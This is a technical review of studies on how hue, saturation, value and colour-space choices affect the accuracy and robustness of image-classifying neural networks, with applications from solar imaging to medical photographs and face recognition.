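The single shift estimates how often a random change of hue causes a mistake. The search measures how often someone can find a mistake by choosing the colours and checking the network's answer each time. A network can do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second. Suppose it classifies every image correctly under 99% of possible shifts. The chance that it classifies one image correctly under all of 1,000 independent random shifts is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Its average accuracy would be 99%, but its accuracy in the search would be close to zero.

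The search fooled the network on almost all the images, so nearly every one has some colour change that causes a mistake. The 14% failure rate alone could not show this, because the same 14% of images might have failed under every shift. We can't attribute all the mistakes the search found to hue, because its later tries also changed the saturation, sometimes by enough to make the image almost grey or extremely vivid.

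The search result is useful for assessing deliberate attacks, while the average over a realistic range of shifts is more useful for ordinary changes in lighting or cameras. The lowest point on a hue curve is a third measure. It uses the same angle for every image, whereas the search finds a different colour change for each.

The same search reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%. Its training had protected it against small changes to individual pixels, but a hue shift can change pixels a lot. A VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images was still 69.1% accurate under the search, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 89.9%.

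### Wrong colours against no colour

In psychology experiments, people name objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in wrong colours. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) tested CNNs under the same three conditions. It produced wrong colours by moving the green numbers into the red channel, the blue numbers into the green and the red numbers into the blue, which is exactly a hue shift of 240°. Red strawberries become blue, and the burnt orange (200, 100, 50) becomes (100, 50, 200).

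Networks trained on six datasets, including photographs of birds, flowers and pets, were always most accurate on the original colours, less accurate on greyscale and least accurate when the hues were shifted to wrong colours. Shifting the hue keeps saturation and value, so it removes less information than greyscale does, but it causes more mistakes. The networks must therefore be using the wrong hues as evidence for wrong labels.

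Part of the difference may come from how unfamiliar the images look. Singh and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the altered training images with the originals. On one dataset it was 0.06 for greyscale and 0.1 for wrong colours, so the wrong colours were also further from what the network had seen.

The same order appeared with BagNet-9, a network that examines patches of nine by nine pixels and ignores their arrangement. ResNet-18, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, which can use the whole image, behaved similarly, although we might expect BagNet-9 to depend more on colour because it has no access to an object's overall shape. The dataset made more difference than the network. For example, networks lost much more on 200 species of birds than on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Singh and colleagues suggested that the number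 of labels or the kind of object might explain this, but did not test either idea. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced the losses, in line with the later results of Burgert and colleagues.

### Separating hue from saturation

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compared hue with saturation by setting each to 0 in turn and leaving value unchanged. They used 49,101 ImageNet photographs, after excluding those without colour.

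| Network | Original | Hue set to 0° | Saturation set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.6% | 67.4% |
| DenseNet | 77.1% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |
| MobileNet | 71.9% | 59.5% | 56.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 65.7% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 35.6% | 32.6% |

Neither alteration isolates the effect of losing one channel. De and Pedersen found that the networks favoured labels such as "pomegranate", "red wine" and "meat market" for the reddened images, so the drop in score on those images includes the effect of misleading evidence. Setting the saturation to 0 removes the hue too. Saturation may have been useful to ResNet even though its two scores are almost the same, because the saturation left in the reddened images could have helped about as much as the red cast did harm.

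Images with a saturation of 0 contain only value, so the last column shows the results for value alone. ResNet keeps 86% of its accuracy and AlexNet keeps 57%. None of the experiments in this line of work removes value while keeping hue and saturation, so they don't show how much accuracy a trained network would lose without value.

De and Pedersen's results in other colour spaces show how much the replacement value matters. In CIELAB, ResNet's accuracy fell to 72.0% when a\* was set to zero and 69.8% when b\* was. In YCbCr, it fell to 57.9% when Cb was set to zero and 39.4% when Cr was. Zero is the neutral value for a\* and b\*, but the neutral value for Cb and Cr in 8-bit images is 128. De and Pedersen report that their YCbCr images had strong yellow and cyan tinges, which suggests that they set the 8-bit values to 0. If so, the lower scores mostly measure the effect of a strong colour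 cast.

Testing a range of values avoids relying on one arbitrary constant. In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023) shifted the hue of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by 10° to 350°, in steps of 10°. They also varied how vivid the images were, using a colour gain from 0 (greyscale) through 1 (the original) to 2 (much more vivid), in steps of 0.05.

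The gain comes from the Python imaging library Pillow and differs from a change to HSV's saturation. For each channel x of a pixel with luma Y, it calculates:

x′ = Y + g × (x − Y)

With a gain of 0.5, the burnt orange (200, 100, 50) becomes (162, 112, 87). Its hue stays at 20° and its luma at 124, but its saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.46 and its value from 200 to 162. This is the closest to a saturation-only result in this group of experiments. It holds hue and luma fixed instead of hue and value, except where a high gain pushes a channel outside the valid range.

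| Network | Original accuracy | Mean accuracy, hue shifts | Mean accuracy, colour gains | Labels unchanged, hue shifts | Labels unchanged, colour gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 33.1% | 50.5% | 43.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 55.2% | 68.8% | 65.9% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 54.8% | 66.8% | 65.9% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 71.3% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 66.1% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 94.6% |

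Mertens and colleagues conclude that the networks are more sensitive to hue than to saturation. The averages support this only for the ranges tested. Most of the hue shifts are drastic, since AlexNet's accuracy falls steeply up to about 30° and levels off near 80°, while most of the colour gains are mild. Removing all colour, with a gain of 0, lowers accuracy nearly as much as the average hue shift. AlexNet loses 40.2% of its accuracy without colour and an average of 41.5% over the hue shifts. For VGG16 the figures are 18.8% and 22.9%.

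At a gain of 0, Pillow produces a greyscale image that contains luma, so AlexNet's loss there can help to compare luma with value. AlexNet lost only slightly more on De and Pedersen's value images, 42.5% of its accuracy. Cases like the blue road sign with white lettering therefore seem too rare in ImageNet to change the overall score much.

Accuracy alone understates how often hue shifts changed AlexNet's answers. Across all hue shifts, the network kept its answer for 52.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, but for only 30.5% of those it had got wrong. Multiplying 52.8% by the original accuracy of 56.6% gives 29.9%, the share of all images that stayed correct. Average accuracy after the shifts was 33.1%, so another 3.2% of images went from wrong to correct.

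When a hue shift changed AlexNet's answer, the new label had often been well below the top of the network's original ranking of 1,000 labels. On average it had been about 58 places below the top, or about 11 places for shifts of up to 30°. A few very large jumps raise these averages, but they still show that the network was not only swapping its top two labels.

Mertens and colleagues also tested EmoNet, which predicts the emotion that a picture evokes in a viewer. Its developers replaced the last layer of AlexNet and trained only that layer on emotion labels. EmoNet kept 48.9% of its answers over the hue shifts and 75.8% over the colour gains, compared with 43.1% and 74.6% for AlexNet. Since ImageNet has no emotion labels, these figures measure stability, not accuracy. EmoNet also has only 20 labels, so a change in its scores may be less likely to change which label scores highest. The similarity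 still suggests that a network built on another network's early layers inherits much of that network's sensitivity to colour.

Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity comes from the network's design or its training data. Mertens and colleagues write in an extended abstract that it appears to be a property of the design, whereas Singh and colleagues attribute it mainly to the dataset. Results from AlexNet support the first view, since it kept 43% to 45% of its labels whether it was trained on ordinary ImageNet, stylised ImageNet or photographs of places. But ResNet-50 kept 80.0% of its labels after ordinary training and only 63.2% after training on stylised images. The ResNet-34 results in *The Shape of Events* are stronger evidence against a fixed property of the design, because networks with the same layers lost from 1 to 15 points over the hue angles, depending on how they were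 trained.

### Copying and reordering the channels of solar images

Some images have colours that add no information to the recorded brightness. Birch, Régnier and Morton (2026), in *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations*, trained a network to find solar prominences, which are structures of relatively cool gas suspended above the Sun's surface. Their images came from a NASA satellite that records one ultraviolet brightness per pixel. A colour map had given each brightness a fixed colour, from black through red to yellow and white.

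The detector, a YOLOv5 network, draws boxes around the prominences. It found 75% of those in the test set, and 68% of its boxes were correct. To check whether it relied on the colour map, Birch and colleagues copied the red, green or blue channel of 15 test images into all three inputs, which made the images grey. The detector found some prominences in the red copies and none in the green or blue ones.

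Those failures are weak evidence about the network, because the colour map puts faint light almost entirely into the red channel. The prominences are clear there, but the green channel lacks much of their detail and the blue channel shows only the brightest regions, so a person would struggle with the green and blue copies too. The success with the red copies is more informative, because it shows that the detector can find at least some prominences without hue or saturation.

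The researchers then reordered the channels. Detection worked best when the red channel stayed in place. It was worst with the 240° hue shift that Singh and colleagues had used, which puts the green channel in the red input and the nearly empty blue channel in the green input. A 120° shift is equally large in the opposite direction, but it puts the red channel in the green input, and the detector still found some prominences. The network had therefore learned to depend on having most of the detail in its first input and some in its second.

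This happened even though Birch and colleagues randomly varied the hue during training to reduce such dependence. Fifteen images are too few for a precise estimate, but the problem was clear enough for them to abandon the colour map. They trained a new detector whose three inputs were a greyscale image, a version with enhanced detail and a version without the solar disk. It found 78% of the labelled prominences, compared with 75% before, and 67% of its boxes were correct. They then inspected a sample of the boxes counted as mistakes and estimated that about 74% contained real prominences that the people labelling the colour-mapped images had missed.

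## Training networks on selected channels

To address their detector's dependence on the colour map, Birch and colleagues trained a new detector on different inputs. Researchers can do the same to measure the information available in each channel.

### The procedure

The full experiment trains one network design on seven versions of the same photographs: hue, saturation and value alone, the three pairs, and all three channels together. To keep the number of weights equal, a researcher can give every network the same number of input channels and fill the missing ones with zeros. All networks should start from random weights, because weights pretrained on ImageNet would favour the versions that most resemble ordinary photographs. Many training programs also change image hue at random. The researcher has to switch this off because it would destroy the information that the hue-only network is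 supposed to learn.

Networks trained on different channels have to be compared on images they were not trained on. *Fruit recognition from images using deep learning* (2017) trained a network on several versions of a collection of fruit photographs. Greyscale gave the best accuracy on the training images, which the network could memorise, but very weak results on the test images.

Each version also needs its own settings, especially the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) trained one CNN design on several colour spaces. The network trained on CIELAB images had made no progress after 10,000 steps. CIELAB contains essentially the same information as RGB, so the failure must come from the training. A hue-only network could fail for the same reason.

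Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. The researcher should choose the settings on a separate validation set and put the same effort into tuning each version.

Networks need to be trained on pairs of channels as well as single ones because the channels carry overlapping information. Suppose that guessing distinguishes lemons from limes with 50% accuracy, and that networks reach 95% with hue alone, 80% with value alone and 96% with both. Value improves accuracy by 30 percentage points over guessing but by only one point over hue alone, so a single figure cannot describe its contribution.

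Published experiments cover only part of this grid. Most compare complete colour spaces with each other or with greyscale, and very few train a network on hue alone or saturation alone.

### What the scores measure

A network's score on a single channel gives only a lower bound on the information available in that channel, so it is useful to also train a network on all three HSV channels. HSV can be converted back to RGB, so the two contain the same information apart from rounding. If a network does worse on HSV than on RGB, the difference is due to the encoding, which probably lowers the hue-only score somewhat too.

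None of the seven scores shows what a network would use if it had full colour. The information a network can learn from selected channels can differ greatly from what it uses with full colour, as in *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks to recognise disease in 47,238 frames from cameras that 43 patients had swallowed. Some networks received only red, green and blue values. Others also received a map of where blood was likely, calculated from those values, and a map of how the camera's light fades away from the centre.

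The performance measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The extra channels raised the AUC, averaged over the labels and six seeds, from 0.760 to 0.783. It rose with five of the six seeds. If the channels made no difference and each seed were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, at least five would show a rise about 11% of the time. The most consistent gain was for lymphangiectasia, a swelling of the lymph vessels in the gut, where the AUC went from 0.238 to 0.337 and rose with every seed. Both figures are below 0.5, so the networks still usually scored frames without the condition higher than frames with it.

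Yang and colleagues then set the two extra channels to zero in the trained networks, which kept 91% of the gain. The blood map seems to have changed what the network learned to do with the ordinary colour channels, and the network hardly needed the map by the end of training. Both tests were needed to see this, because the ablation alone would suggest that the map was almost worthless, and the retraining result alone would suggest that the network relied on it.

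### Colour statistics from ear photographs

The form of channel-only training that takes the least compute fits a simple classifier, rather than a neural network, to a few numbers from each image, such as the mean and standard deviation of each channel. This discards the image's layout, so the classifier can't use the outlines that remain in a hue image.

In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression models on colour statistics from photographs of eardrums from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, here that the ear is abnormal. One model received the mean and standard deviation of hue, saturation and value. The other received only the standard deviation of saturation, which measures how much vividness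 varies across the photograph. The table gives the AUCs, first on held-out images from the same source and then on the other two sources.

| Training source | Numbers used | Same source | Chile | Ohio | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | All six | 0.91 | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Ohio | All six | 0.92 | 0.66 | – | 0.67 |
| Türkiye | All six | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.81 | – |
| Chile | Saturation spread | 0.89 | – | 0.87 | 0.66 |
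| Ohio | Saturation spread | 0.86 | 0.85 | – | 0.66 |
| Türkiye | Saturation spread | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |

In the images from Chile and Ohio, a single measure of saturation separates normal from abnormal ears quite well, even though it contains no information about the shape of the eardrum. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut. Saturation depends strongly on lighting and camera settings, so the abnormal ears may have been photographed differently.

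Their other results support this. They covered the eardrum with a black oval and trained four neural networks on the rest of each image. In Chile and Ohio, the networks still reached AUCs above 0.90 on held-out images from the same source, but only 0.33 to 0.76 when tested on images from a different source. Near-duplicates explain part of the high scores in Chile, where 52% of the test images had one in the training set. In Ohio, 117 images that shared one photographic style all showed normal ears, while 90 in another style mostly showed ears with fluid behind the eardrum.

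But disease could account for some of the saturation spread. The abnormal ears in the Chilean set had earwax, chronic infection or scarring, all of which can change the colours in the picture. Measuring the spread only in the skin around the eardrum, or photographing the same ears with different cameras, would help to show whether it does.

The transfer from Chile to Ohio is less impressive than the AUC of 0.87 makes it look. A logistic regression on one number ranks the images by that number, and AUC depends only on the ranking. Any such model with a positive weight therefore gets the same AUC on the same images, whatever its training set, which is why the Chilean and Turkish models both score 0.87 on Ohio. This AUC shows that saturation varies more in Ohio's abnormal images too.

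By the same reasoning, the Turkish model ranks images exactly as the Chilean and Ohio models do. Those models score 0.66 on Turkish images, so the difference from the 0.52 for Türkiye must come from the choice of test images. The 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.61, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the external tests, which probably used many more images. Saturation spread is therefore a weak cue in the Turkish set, but probably not a useless one. Xu and colleagues take the Turkish model's better results on the other sources as a sign that it relied less on artefacts, but this can't be right because saturation spread is the model's only input.

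With all six numbers, the models do slightly better on their own source and mostly worse on other sources. In the Chilean model, each one-unit rise in mean value (brightness) multiplies the odds of "abnormal" by 0.91, so the model is more likely to call darker images abnormal. In the Ohio model the factor is 0.99, so brightness has almost no effect. The Chilean model had learned a pattern in brightness that did not hold in Ohio.

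Xu and colleagues warn that a good result at another hospital is not evidence against a shortcut if both hospitals' images share the same bias, though doctors usually treat it as such. Their networks trained on complete Chilean photographs scored 0.83 to 0.89 on photographs from Ohio, about the same as saturation spread alone. The networks' success in Ohio is therefore not evidence that they had learned to recognise disease, but proving that they relied on saturation would take an ablation.

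### Colour statistics from stained tissue

In stained tissue, colour is more directly connected with disease. Laboratories usually treat thin slices with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the surrounding material pink. Cancerous nuclei tend to contain more DNA and absorb more haematoxylin, so a tumour can look bluer or darker overall.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Beyond Morphology*, measured how informative this colour is on its own. They described each image in three ways that leave out its layout. The most compact description used nine numbers: the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each of the red, green and blue channels. Skewness measures whether a channel's values have a longer tail on the bright side or the dark side. The other two descriptions used histograms, which record the share of pixels in each range of values. One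 covered the RGB channels and included their means and standard deviations, and the other covered the HSV channels.

They tried four standard classifiers. The table shows most of the results for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and had the highest average. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning accuracy is calculated for each class and then averaged.

| Task | Guessing | Nine RGB numbers | RGB histograms | HSV histograms |
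|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon: normal or abnormal | 50% | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| Colon: nine tissue types | 11% | 70% | 71% | 74% |
| Breast: benign or malignant, 40× | 50% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Breast: benign or malignant, 100× | 50% | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Breast: benign or malignant, 200× | 50% | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| Breast: four cancer subtypes, 40× | 25% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Breast: invasive cancer or normal | 50% | 79% | 80% | 72% |
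| Lung: benign or two cancers | 33% | 75% | 79% | 71% |

Colour statistics separate broad tissue types well but cancer subtypes poorly. Kheiri and colleagues explain that the subtypes stain similarly and differ mainly in how the cells are arranged.

The results at 200× magnification look wrong. All 12 combinations of classifier and description scored between 30% and 39% on the two-class task, where guessing would give about 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest an error in the labels or the table. Also, 11 of the 12 scores for the four subtypes at 200× are identical to those at 100×. Kheiri and colleagues call the two-class results close to chance and suggest that fine structure matters more at high magnification, but it would be unwise to conclude anything about magnification from these numbers.

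The 87% result for abnormal colon tissue is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a classifier could get many of the images right by separating pale ones from dark ones. The "normal" group included fat, mucus and empty background, which are mostly pale, while the "abnormal" group included dense clusters of immune cells, which are darker.

HSV histograms had the highest average for random forests, 60.3% over all ten tasks, compared with 59.3% for RGB histograms and 57.7% for the nine numbers. HSV has an advantage here because separate RGB histograms lose the connection between a pixel's three values. For example, an image that is half pure red and half cyan has the same RGB histograms as one that is half white and half black, because in both images each channel is 255 in half the pixels and 0 in the other half. Their saturation histograms are completely different, because the program calculates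 saturation from all three values of a pixel before counting. Despite this advantage, RGB histograms did better on the lung images and on invasive breast cancer.

It is still unclear whether these scores reflect biology or a shortcut. Kheiri and colleagues note that laboratories stain and scan their slides differently, so if most examples of one cancer come from one hospital, a classifier can learn that hospital's colours. The best test would use slides from laboratories that contributed nothing to the training set. If accuracy stayed high across many of these laboratories, stain absorption would be the more likely explanation.

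### Comparisons of whole colour spaces

For neural networks, most of the evidence comes from training on complete colour spaces. Gowda and Yuan (2019), in *ColorNet*, trained a small CNN on ten versions of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 78.89% with RGB, 78.57% with HSV and 80.43% with CIELAB, and between 78.7% and 79.0% with the other seven. The gap between RGB and HSV is only 32 of the 10,000 test images and could easily be chance, since the paper gives one accuracy for each colour space. CIELAB's lead is larger, but Mishkin and colleagues' network failed to learn with CIELAB, which is another sign that training settings can matter more than the choice of colour space.

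Accuracy on individual classes varied more. The network recognised one class with 82% accuracy in YPbPr, a close relative of YCbCr, and 72% in HED, a space designed for stained tissue. With 1,000 test images per class, this is a difference of 100 images, too many to attribute to the choice of test images. But retraining on the same colour space can also raise accuracy on one class while lowering it on another, and without results from several seeds we can't tell how much of the difference this explains.

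Gowda and Yuan then averaged the outputs of networks trained on different colour spaces. Combining RGB and HSV gave 81.42% accuracy, and combining five spaces gave 83.61%. They conclude that the spaces complement each other, but the gain may come from averaging itself, which usually improves accuracy even when all the networks use RGB, because their random mistakes partly cancel out. A fair comparison would average five RGB networks trained with different seeds. The same doubt applies to their larger model, which replaced one DenseNet-121 with seven and reduced the error on ImageNet from 25.0% to 17.7%.

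Later comparisons show that the choice of colour space can matter, but their results differ on which space is best. Oza (2019), in *Analytical study of color spaces for object recognition in convolutional neural networks*, found that HSV did distinctly worse than RGB, YCbCr and CIELAB. None of those three was clearly best, and the ranking depended on the network. Xian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Network Image Classification Based on Different Color Spaces*, trained five CNNs on four datasets in nine colour spaces. The choice of space significantly affected accuracy, and some classes were more sensitive to it than others. Combining two spaces gave better results than any single space on most of the datasets.

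Mishkin and colleagues found that RGB gave the highest accuracy of the colour spaces they tried on ImageNet, 47.1% for a small network on reduced images. Training and testing on ordinary greyscale images lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and using a greyscale conversion that the network learned lowered it by 5.2. These networks were trained on grey images, so unfamiliarity can't explain the loss. This makes it a fairer estimate of what colour adds on ImageNet than the drop when a network trained on colour images is tested on grey ones, though it applies to a small and now very old network.

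### Conversions that a network can learn itself

A network can reproduce some colour conversions exactly. YCbCr's channels are weighted sums of red, green and blue, and so is the output of a first-layer filter before negative sums become zero. A filter that responds only to luma in YCbCr is the same as an RGB filter with weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. In general, if the matrix M converts an RGB pixel x and the filter has weights w, then

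w · (Mx) = (Mᵀw) · x

so an RGB network with weights Mᵀw gives the same result. Apart from a constant offset, which the network can also learn, RGB and YCbCr networks of the same design can calculate the same things.

Networks trained on different colour encodings of the same images may still learn different things, because training starts from random weights and stops after a limited time. Brightness varies far more than colour in most photographs. Converting the images to YCbCr and dividing each channel by its standard deviation makes the colour differences as large as the brightness differences, so a network may learn to use them sooner. The benefit would depend on how much colour helps to distinguish the classes.

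HSV is harder to imitate. Value is the largest of three numbers, which a network can calculate from differences with negative results set to zero:

max(R, G) = G + max(R − G, 0)

Repeating the step with blue gives V. Saturation also needs a division, which a network can only approximate, and this is hardest near black. Hue needs a division too, and its value jumps between the two ends of its scale at red. More layers make such approximations easier, which may be why *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found HSV consistently worse than RGB for face recognition only in its shallowest network.

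Some researchers have added layers to networks to convert between colour spaces. *Color Space Transformation Network* (2015) added a module that generates a 3-by-3 conversion matrix from an image's pixels and trains with the classifier. Mishkin and colleagues put two small layers before their CNN, which mixed each pixel's three values into ten and then back into three. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.5% with one nonlinear function, but a similar pair of layers with another function lowered it to 46.3%. The gain may come from the extra layers as much as from a better colour space.

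The colour space matters more when the network has to produce the colours. Jäckl, Metz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection*, trained networks to divide a scene into objects without any labels. The network describes the scene in several separate "slots" and then reconstructs the image from them, which works best if each slot holds one object. The input was always RGB, but the researchers changed the channels that the network had to reconstruct. A score of 100 means that the slots match the objects perfectly, and random grouping gives about 0. The averages over six seeds were:

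| Channels to reconstruct | Plain objects on grey | Textured objects and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| HSV | 43.8 | 86.7 |
| Greyscale | 87.6 | 63.6 |
| Red only | 92.6 | 61.8 |

HSV gave by far the worst results on the plain scenes and by far the best on the textured ones. Jäckl and colleagues suspect that the jump in hue disrupted the plain scenes. The grey background may have made this worse, because the hue of grey is unstable and the network had to reproduce that hue over most of the image. In the textured scenes, hue and saturation distinguished objects from backgrounds of similar brightness. The red channel alone did almost as well as RGB on the plain scenes but about ten points worse on the textured ones.

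Adding saturation to the RGB targets avoids the jump. It raised the smaller network's score on textured scenes with new shapes and materials from 65.6 to 82.5. The extra channel increased the penalty for saturation errors during training but added no new information, because saturation is calculated from RGB.

Changing the input had less effect. With RGB as the target, networks given HSV scored 68.3 on the textured scenes, compared with 71.7 for networks given RGB. The HSV scores varied by about 7 points either way across three seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

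## Face recognition networks trained on colour, grey and HSV images

Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) trained face recognition networks on selected channels, inspected the weights these networks had learned, and tested already trained networks. The title of their paper, *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, refers to the absence of colour vision. In this first version, from September 2023, the only networks they trained themselves were ResNet-50s, each trained once. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2024) presented a revised version under the same title at a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. They then added a smaller and a larger network, repeated the main training runs, and published the extended version as *What's color got to do with it?* in *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science* in 2025.

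### The networks and their accuracy

A face matcher has to compare photographs of people who were not in its training set. Its network converts each cropped 112 by 112 pixel image of a face into a list of 512 numbers. The matcher then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is highest when their numbers are in the same proportions, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

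During training, the network learns to sort photographs by person. A loss function measures its errors and requires a margin between different people. *What's color got to do with it?* uses both ArcFace, a loss function with a fixed margin, and AdaFace, which adapts the margin to image quality.

The training photographs came from WebFace4M, a collection of 4.2 million web photographs of about 205,000 people. Bhatta and colleagues first removed about 246,000 grey photographs, in which every pixel had equal red, green and blue values. They then trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers from random weights. For each size and loss function, they trained five networks on RGB images, one on greyscale images copied into all three inputs, and one on HSV images.

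Five benchmarks measured how accurately the networks determined whether two photographs showed the same person. Some pair photographs of people at different ages or from different angles. The networks trained on grey images were tested on colour photographs, and the HSV networks on photographs in HSV. The table gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks, with the standard deviation over the RGB runs.

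| Network | Loss function | RGB | Grey | HSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ArcFace | 96.38% ± 0.07 | 96.13% | 96.13% |
| ResNet-50 | ArcFace | 97.28% ± 0.08 | 97.19% | 97.34% |
| ResNet-101 | ArcFace | 97.45% ± 0.11 | 97.48% | 97.47% |
| ResNet-18 | AdaFace | 96.08% ± 0.09 | 95.71% | 95.96% |
| ResNet-50 | AdaFace | 97.18% ± 0.05 | 97.10% | 97.14% |
| ResNet-101 | AdaFace | 97.40% ± 0.06 | 97.33% | 97.42% |

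Training without colour makes little difference. The ResNet-18 trained on grey images with ArcFace scores 0.25 percentage points below the RGB average, or about 7% more errors. The difference is smaller for ResNet-101, and with ArcFace the grey network scores slightly higher.

Bhatta and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether such differences could be due to chance. If the RGB runs have mean m and standard deviation s, and the other network scores x, the test calculates:

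t = (m − x) / (s / √5)

For the ResNet-18 trained on grey images with ArcFace, this gives t = 0.25 / (0.07 / √5) = 8.0, which is highly significant. But the formula treats x as exact, although a second grey run would probably have scored slightly differently. If grey runs vary as much as RGB runs, the divisor should be s × √(1 + 1/5), which lowers t to 3.3. This drop is still significant at the 5% level, as is the drop for the grey ResNet-18 with AdaFace. The drops for the HSV ResNet-18 and the grey ResNet-50, both with AdaFace, were significant in the original test but are not with the larger divisor.

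By the same calculation, the true difference for ResNet-101 with ArcFace could be about 0.3 points in either direction. That is more than the drop in ResNet-18, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence of no difference.

Two harder benchmarks, IJB-B and IJB-C, give better evidence that the gap between colour and grey training is smaller in deeper networks. The score is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepts at a threshold that also accepts 0.01% of different-person pairs. On IJB-C with ArcFace, grey training lowered the score from 95.16% to 94.57% for ResNet-18, but only from 97.28% to 97.24% for ResNet-101. With AdaFace, the gap narrowed from 0.53 points for ResNet-18 to 0.16 for ResNet-101. The gap also narrowed on IJB-B, but the ResNet-101 trained with AdaFace still lost 0.35 points without colour.

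Training on computer-generated faces gave a less consistent result. With ArcFace, the gap narrowed from 0.72 points for ResNet-18 to 0.09 for ResNet-101, but with AdaFace it narrowed only from 0.53 to 0.47. *What's color got to do with it?* describes the gap as shrinking with depth on these faces too, which fits only the ArcFace results.

### Testing a colour-trained matcher on grey photographs

All these scores concern the information available in grey photographs. To test whether trained networks rely on colour, Bhatta and colleagues used an ArcFace network that others had trained on colour photographs and a commercial matcher whose training data they did not know. They ran both on pairs of photographs from MORPH, a collection of about 127,000 images of 26,400 people, first in colour and then in greyscale.

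Each pair of images received nearly the same similarity score in greyscale as in colour, with a correlation between the two scores of about 0.97 for the ArcFace network and 0.96 for the commercial matcher. The pattern was the same for Black and white men and women, so differences in accuracy between these groups probably do not come from the colour channels.

The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the plots combine pairs of the same person, which have high scores, with pairs of different people, which have low ones. The gap between the two groups produces a high correlation even if removing colour considerably changes the scores within each group. Error rates at a fixed threshold would show more directly whether the changes matter. Still, the points lie close to the line of equality, as one would expect from a matcher that hardly relies on colour.

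### Why depth may matter

*What's color got to do with it?* suggests that a shallow network cannot learn intricate features, so it depends more on simple ones such as colour. A deeper network can build a more detailed description of the face from light and dark alone, so colour adds less. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate depth, because ResNet-101 also has many more weights than ResNet-18.

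Part of the ResNet-18 drop may also come from training on grey images and testing on colour ones. A network trained on three identical channels ends up with nearly equal weights for red, green and blue, so on a colour photograph it uses the plain average of the three. Its training images contained luma, a weighted average in which green has more than half the weight.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this mismatch because Bhatta and colleagues both trained and tested networks with a single input channel on grey photographs. The ResNet-18 scored 96.24% with ArcFace, up from 96.13%, and 95.94% with AdaFace, up from 95.71%. The gap to the RGB networks shrank to 0.14 points in both cases. The mismatch may therefore account for about half of the original drop, although some of the improvement could be chance because each figure comes from a single run.

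Grey photographs also take up less disk space, 67 gigabytes compared with 96 for the colour versions. Filling the saved space with more grey photographs brought the training set to 5.5 million images of 282,000 people. Trained on this larger set with ArcFace, ResNet-50 reached 97.42% accuracy and ResNet-101 reached 97.56%, slightly above the RGB averages. The comparison is fair for someone with limited storage, but it does not show that grey images are better for training, because the RGB networks did not get the extra photographs.

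### Reading the first layer of an HSV network

Each of the 64 filters in the first layer covers three by three pixels, so it has nine weights for each input channel. In an HSV network, a filter calculates this sum over its nine positions:

Σ (w_H × H + w_S × S + w_V × V)

If all nine hue weights are zero, the filter ignores hue. If they are zero in every filter, later layers can infer hue only where it correlates with saturation or value.

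Bhatta and colleagues plotted the weights of ResNet-50 networks trained with ArcFace. In the HSV network, the hue weights were generally near zero, the saturation weights varied more and the value weights varied by far the most. In the RGB network, about a third of the filters had shrunk to zero. Most of the others had similar patterns for red, green and blue, so they responded mainly to light and dark. Only a few differed clearly between the channels, including one that detected spots or lines mostly in red.

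They conclude that the HSV network takes more information from value than from the other two channels. This may be right, but small hue weights could have several other causes.

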